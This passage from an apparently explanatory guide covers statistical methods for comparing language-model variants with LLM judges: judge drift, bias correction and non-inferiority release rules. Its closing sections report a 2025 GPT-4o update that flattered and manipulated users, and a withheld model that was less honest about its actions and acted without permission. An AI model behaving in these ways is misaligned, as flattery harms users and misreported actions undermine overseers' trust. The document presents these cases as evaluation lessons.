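A fall of 133 points equals about half a point on a scale from 0 to 4, ten times the 0.05-point shift the developer was trying to measure. The direction of the change is also unpredictable, since one Sonnet update made the judge more lenient and the next made it much stricter.

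Judges' agreement with people changed in four of the five cases, which refuted Sunkavalli's further expectation that a judge's severity could change while its agreement stayed the same. Checking agreement would therefore often show that a judge had changed, but not how far or in which direction its scores had moved.

Sunkavalli's audit also did not confirm the expectation that severity reorders a ranking of judges. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by their agreement with people, corrected each one for severity, and ranked them again. Sixteen pairs swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and chance alone could have produced one of up to 0.107. The audit could therefore have detected only reversals larger than about 0.11. A developer can reasonably choose a judge by its agreement with people, but has to measure its severity separately.

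A judge's severity can vary with the quality of the answer. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, while on another set they did the opposite. If a judge is generous to weak answers and harsh on strong ones, an improvement to answers that were already good would look smaller than it is.

### Re-scoring an anchor set

A developer can check whether a judge has changed by having it periodically rescore an anchor set, a fixed set of answers that people have also scored. Because the answers are the same, the paired difference between the old and new scores shows how much the judge's scoring has changed. Comparing both sets of scores with the human scores shows which version of the judge agrees more closely with people.

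In Sunkavalli's tests, re-scoring 20 anchor essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, each with a probability of at least 86%. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. The paired differences had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so according to the formula for the minimum detectable effect, 20 essays can reliably detect only shifts of roughly 30 to 65 points.

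That is enough to catch a large change but not to treat old and new scores as interchangeable. On a scale from 0 to 4, ruling out a drift of 0.05 points would take about 110 anchor answers at the lower standard deviation and over 500 at the higher one. When that many are needed, having the new judge rescore the original's stored answers is usually simpler.

If that isn't possible, the developer can use the anchor set to adjust the scores. Sunkavalli calibrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 human-scored essays, which removed the false 133-point decline on average. Any single calibration could be off by about 13 points, or 0.05 on the 0-to-4 scale. Calibration improves individual scores only a little. Subtracting each judge's average offset reduced the typical error per essay only from 191 points to 160, because the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

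Anyone who uses a judge through a company's servers should choose a dated version where the company offers one, and store the anchor scores. Some model names are aliases, so the model behind the name can change without notice. Versions can also become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did for Sunkavalli partway through the study. After that, only stored scores could show how it had graded.

### When the variant is related to the judge

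Even an unchanged judge may favor a model related to it. Self-preference means that a judge scores its own answers higher than their quality justifies, and family preference extends this to models from the same developer. A higher score alone doesn't prove either bias, because those answers may be better.

*Play Favorites*, which the discussion of length control mentioned, separates the two with human scores. Nine models each answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers, and three trained people also scored every answer on up to six qualities. A regression then estimated

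judge's score = judge's baseline + slope × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers

The baseline and slope account for judges that are more severe than people or use a different range of scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Adjusting for length hardly changed the estimates.

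*Play Favorites* reports that the self-preference was comparable to a gap of 0.02 between two leading models, on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. That equals 0.08 points on a scale from 0 to 4, again more than the shift of 0.05. These models are now old, and their results varied so much that a developer can't assume a current judge has the same bias, or any bias.

If the original and the variant both belong to the judge's family, a bonus of the same size for both would cancel out. But if the developer replaced a Llama model with a fine-tuned GPT model and had GPT judge both, only the new model would get the bonus. Fine-tuning a Llama model on answers written by GPT might have a similar effect by teaching it GPT's style, though the study did not test this. The simplest precaution is to repeat the comparison with a judge from a family unrelated to either model or its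 training data. If the variant's lead disappears, the developer needs human ratings to find out which judge is right.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can estimate what its scores would be without those errors. The calculation is easiest when the judge either accepts or rejects each answer. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects.

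Suppose 70% of the original's answers are good, and the judge classifies 90% of good answers and 80% of bad ones correctly. It accepts

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69.0%

If 75% of the variant's answers are good, the judge accepts

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 72.5%

A true gap of 5 points thus shows up as 3.5. Now suppose the variant is no better than the original, but its smoother style makes bad answers harder to spot, so the judge rejects only 75% of them. It then accepts

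0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 70.5%

The scores differ by 1.5 points with no difference in quality, and testing more prompts would only make the developer more confident in the gap. A variant that was really two points worse, with 68% good answers, would score 69.2% and appear as good as the original.

The usual remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and came from epidemiology, where researchers used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

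true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by solving the equation in the example for the true share. For the improved variant, the correction gives (0.725 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 75%, which matches the true share.

In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, and those estimates are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Before a small-sample adjustment, it uses

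variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the accepted share, θ the corrected share, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The judge has scored n test answers, and people have labelled m₁ answers good and m₀ bad. With 1,000 test answers and 100 labels of each kind, the original's corrected score has a margin of error of about 8 points. The uncorrected score has a margin of 3 points, but its interval is centred on the wrong value. In simulations with a somewhat worse judge, Lee and colleagues found that the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true share, while the corrected one did about 95% of the time.

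Scoring more test answers does little to narrow the margin. Even with an unlimited number, the margin in the example would be 6.8 points, because the 200 human labels limit the precision. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and the developer ignored the judge, the margin would be 6.4 points. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges improved on human labels alone on votes from Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must classify at least about 85% of each correctly before the correction can be more precise than human labels alone.

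### Why a correction can point the wrong way

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the labelled answers as on the test answers. A developer who accepts this assumption can save money by labelling only one model's answers and using the resulting error rates for every variant. But the smoother variant in the example breaks the assumption. With the original's error rates, the variant's corrected score is (0.705 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 72.1%, so the correction widens the false gap from 1.5 points to 2.1.

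Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can happen with real models. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
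| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put it far behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Separate error rates removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful.

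The problem shows up in Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Because the correction divides by J, a low value magnifies every error in the other figures. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. These checks can miss a problem. In mathematics they looked acceptable, but the correction with shared error rates still made an almost exact tie look like a clear win for Qwen.

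PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human average on labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on test answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

Suppose people accept 70% of a variant's labelled answers, and the judge accepts 68% of the same answers and 71% of the test answers. If λ is 0.6, the estimate is 70 + 0.6 × (71 − 68), or 71.8%. PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight and the estimate stays close to the human average. It had the most reliable results in Fiedler's comparison, although it still overstated Gemma's lead in biology.

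Lee and colleagues object that methods of this type can be biased when the share of good answers differs between the labelled set and the test set, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction is not. This is a serious problem for a developer who reuses an old labelled set, but it matters less in a planned comparison, where the developer can draw the labelled prompts at random from the same source as the test prompts and have people label both models' answers. A change in style is the greater danger when comparing a variant with its original, so labelling both models' answers is worth the effort.

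Recent applications show the value and limits of correction. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge classified 65,704 pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers as similar or not. The researchers estimated the judge's sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8% from 164 labelled pairs, and their intervals account for the uncertainty in both estimates. Correction was less successful in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), where 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%. The paper reports the uncorrected values as its main results and treats the impossible ones as a sign that the method failed.

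*Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a reported fault rate near zero is almost no guide to the true rate when the judge misses most faults. If the judge catches only 20% of faults, a reported rate of 2% could mean a true rate of 10%. If it reports no faults at all, no formula can put an upper limit on the true rate without human labels.

For scores from 0 to 4, a developer can apply the same idea to paired differences. Suppose a judge puts the variant 0.20 points ahead on 1,000 prompts, with a margin of error of 0.06. People then score both models' answers to another 200 prompts, and on those the judge's estimate of the variant's lead is 0.12 points higher than theirs. Subtracting this leaves a lead of 0.08. If the gap between the judge's and people's paired differences has a standard deviation of 1.0, the new margin of error is 0.15, so the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.23. Because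 the interval includes zero, 200 human comparisons are too few to show that quality has improved, even though the judge's score has clearly risen.

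## Choosing between two variants when the scores point different ways

Even when the scores are sound, they can point to different models for release. Suppose a company runs model A and has fine-tuned it to make variant B. Both answer the same 500 prompts, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 4.

| Score | Change from A to B | SD of paired differences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.06 | 0.9 | −0.02 to +0.14 |
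| Correctness | −0.08 | 0.7 | −0.14 to −0.02 |
| Coherence | 0.00 | 0.6 | −0.05 to +0.05 |

B's answers average 290 words and A's average 210. B wins 54% of the pairs before length control.

### What each number suggests on its own

The win rate alone is weak evidence for releasing B, because the margin of error with 500 prompts is about 4 points and B may not be ahead at all. If controlling for length then lowers the rate to 49%, B's small lead may come entirely from its longer answers.

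Someone who read only the helpfulness score would probably call B slightly better or, after looking at the interval, say there was no clear difference. The correctness score alone would favor keeping A, because B's loss on it is significant (*p* = 0.011), even after a correction for testing three scores.

The extra 80 words per answer may contain both useful material and new errors, which would explain why helpfulness rose while correctness fell. Or the judge may rate answers as more helpful just because they are longer. Reading a sample of the added sentences would help show which explanation is right.

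Reading the answers also shows how the loss is distributed. An average fall of 0.08 over 500 prompts is a net loss of 40 points. That loss could come from 40 answers with one small slip each, or from 10 answers that went from fully correct to entirely wrong. The second case is much worse for a model that answers questions about medicines.

### Adding the scores up

One way to decide is to combine the scores into a weighted sum. If helpfulness gets a weight of w and correctness gets the rest,

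weighted change = w × 0.06 − (1 − w) × 0.08

B has the higher weighted score only if helpfulness gets more than 57% of the weight (0.08 / 0.14). The intervals below assume that the changes in the two scores have a correlation of 0.6 across prompts.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weighted change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.038 | −0.10 to +0.02 |
| 50% | −0.010 | −0.07 to +0.05 |
| 70% | +0.018 | −0.05 to +0.09 |

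All three intervals include zero, so at these weights the test can't show which model is better. Helpfulness already reflects correctness, so a weight of 50% on each gives correctness more than half of the influence.

Companies that test changes to websites and apps have used weighted sums for years. They usually run A/B tests, which randomly show some users the old version and others the new one. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) describes a method in which a company states how much each metric is worth relative to the others, then launches a change if the expected benefit outweighs the cost. The company can inflate a metric's weight to protect it, but a large enough gain in another metric can still outweigh a loss in the protected one. If correctness counted four times as much as helpfulness, a gain of more than 0.32 in helpfulness would outweigh B's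 loss of 0.08 in correctness.

Past decisions can help in choosing the weights. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix built a combined metric from the results of earlier experiments. It then estimated how much each of several launch rules would have improved its main long-term goal, and adopted the new metric. By the time of the paper, it had computed this metric for 257 A/B tests. Few language model developers have a comparable record of the long-term effects of their releases.

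Even well-chosen weights may not suit every test. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) studies how to combine a proxy (a convenient stand-in) with the goal itself. As experiments get larger, the best weights shift from the proxy towards the goal, because a large experiment can measure the goal precisely. By the same logic, a developer with 30 human ratings may have to rely mostly on the judge's scores, but can rely mostly on the human ratings once there are 3,000.

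### Accepting no loss at all

A developer who doesn't want to choose weights can choose to release a variant only if it dominates the current model, meaning it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. B scores lower than A on correctness, so the developer would keep A.

Dominance is most useful for shortening a long list. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares 24 compressed coding models on the share of tasks they solve and the energy they use per solved task. The researchers identify the models that no other model dominates and calculate how much each one's energy use could rise before another model dominated it. They highlight an energy difference only if this margin is at least 40% or a repeated measurement supports the difference.

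Without such a precaution, noise can easily decide the result. If B were exactly as good as A on three independent scores, all three measured changes would be zero or better only about one time in eight. A strict dominance rule would therefore reject most harmless variants, and adding more scores would make this worse.

### Setting limits on loss

A more practical rule names one main score to improve and limits how much the others may fall. The limit is called a non-inferiority margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. A variant is non-inferior on a score if the data rule out a loss as large as the margin:

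lower limit of the 95% interval > −margin

As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, this test differs from the usual one because it assumes the new model is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. A variant therefore can't pass just because the test had too few examples to detect a difference.

With a margin of 0.10, B passes on coherence, where the lower limit is −0.05, but fails on correctness, where it is −0.14. The true loss in correctness could still be smaller than 0.10, but the test hasn't shown this.

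The test gave B a fair chance, since with 500 prompts B would have passed about 89% of the time if it had lost no correctness. But if the true loss is 0.08, the developer would need about 9,600 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 0.10. Improving B is probably a better use of the money.

The rule has to use the interval rather than the measured change. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system that automates experiments on recommendation algorithms. It maximizes a weighted score and sets an allowed loss for each protected metric:

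measured change in protected metric ≥ −allowed loss

The sign is reversed for metrics where lower is better. B would pass this check with an allowed loss of 0.10, because its measured change is −0.08. Which of the two checks is used matters little with a lot of data, but with 500 prompts it determines whether B passes on correctness.

A variant can fail a non-inferiority test without being worse. In *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents that must follow policies, four of six variants failed the test at a margin of 0.10 only because their intervals were too wide. The study had just 15 tasks, and the average difference across all six variants was almost zero. B's result is more worrying because its whole interval for correctness lies below zero.

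A variant can also be significantly worse and still pass. *NOLLI* (2026) tests models on puzzles in English and Korean with a margin of 10 percentage points. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, so the paper calls the results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". If B had lost 0.05 in correctness on 2,000 prompts, its interval would run from −0.08 to −0.02. B would then be significantly less correct than A, but by an amount the developer had already decided to accept.

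### Choosing the margin

The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because a margin of 0.15 would have let B through. *PRISM* (2026), a study of methods for steering models that use software tools, applied a reviewer's suggested margin after the main results were known. All five comparisons fell within it, but the paper presents this only as exploratory.

Judge scores have no standard margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 percentage points for accuracy and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action would be especially harmful. The study of compressed coding models allows a loss of 3 points, well below the 5.2 points gained from its smallest upgrade to a larger model. Any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points would have led to the same verdicts in that study. Developers can set a margin for correctness in a similar way, by comparing it with the gain from their last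 worthwhile upgrade.

Small permitted losses can add up. Five releases that each lose 0.08 in correctness would lose 0.40 in total, even if each one passed. To prevent this, the developer can compare each new variant with a fixed older version as well as with the latest one.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how Spotify combines such limits with a main goal. It shows that the non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because a change has to pass all of them and adding another test can't make it easier to launch a bad one. But each extra test can also block a good change. If a good variant has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it passes all three only 51% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about a 93% chance of passing each test, which takes more prompts.

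Suppose the company had decided to release B only if helpfulness rose significantly and neither correctness nor coherence fell by 0.10 or more. B fails on both helpfulness and correctness, so the company keeps A. It could then instruct B to write about 210 words per answer and test it on new prompts to see whether the errors disappear when the answers are shorter.

### The case for a single number

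A team that combines the scores into a single number can rank ten variants at once, follow progress over several years and train a model directly to improve that number. A set of limits may leave three acceptable variants and no way to choose between them. To combine the scores, people must also decide how much each one matters, which they might prefer to avoid. Anyone who releases B has in effect decided that the gain in helpfulness is worth the loss in correctness, and stating the weights lets others challenge that decision.

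These are good reasons to have a main score, but it doesn't have to be a sum of all the scores. The team can track it, train on it, and use it to rank the variants that stay within the limits. Setting the limits is also a value judgement, but a limit on each score would reveal a fall in correctness, whereas a sum can stay level if helpfulness rises at the same time. Training on a single number also rewards the model for exploiting any fault in how that number measures quality.

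### When the scores miss the fault

None of these rules can protect a quality that nobody measures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had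 no evaluation for sycophancy among its release tests. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. According to a New York Times account reported by The Decoder, OpenAI released the version that won its A/B tests because users came back more often, though the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was sycophantic.

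A weighted sum, a dominance rule or a limit on how far any score may fall would probably all have approved the update, because the available scores were favourable. Since then, OpenAI has committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. One case can't show how often such impressions are right, but a developer can respond to testers' objections by measuring the suspected fault before launch, for example by having people rate 100 pairs of answers for flattery.

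A similar failure occurred in 2026, when Anthropic tried to make answers shorter. On April 16, it added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, removing individual lines of the instructions to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. The company that wants to shorten B's answers should therefore test more than their length and average helpfulness.

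In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model that had mixed results. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less prone to laziness than before, but less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to act without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. An average across all three behaviours might have hidden the declines in honesty and asking permission.

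### What to report with every score

*evalci* has a compact format for a single score, in which B's correctness result would read "B minus A: −0.08 points, 95% CI −0.14 to −0.02, paired *p* = 0.011, n = 500".

Readers also need to know the settings and the version of each test, since either can change a score. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its published results for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had misconfigured the original run. It also updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions.

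A short report on B might look like this, with invented details where the example has not supplied them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep A |
| Rule, fixed before scoring | Helpfulness must rise significantly, and the data must rule out a loss of 0.10 in correctness or coherence |
| Models | A, and B fine-tuned from A; same instructions and temperature; one answer per prompt |
| Prompts | 500, drawn at random from last month's user requests, with paraphrases removed |
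| Judge | Dated version, with its full prompt attached; a separate call for each quality; pairs judged in both orders |
| Helpfulness | +0.06 (−0.02 to +0.14), SD 0.9 |
| Correctness | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02), SD 0.7 |
| Coherence | 0.00 (−0.05 to +0.05), SD 0.6 |
| Win rate | 54% raw, 49% length-controlled |
| Average length | 290 words for B, 210 for A |
| Human check | People scored both answers to 100 of the prompts; correctness changed by −0.10 (−0.27 to +0.07), too uncertain to confirm the loss |
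| Judge drift | No change larger than 0.05 on the anchor set since the last release |
| Other comparisons made | None on these prompts; two judge prompts tried on a separate pilot set |
| Not tested | Flattery, long conversations, languages other than English |
| Attached | Scores for every prompt, and the 20 answers that lost the most correctness |
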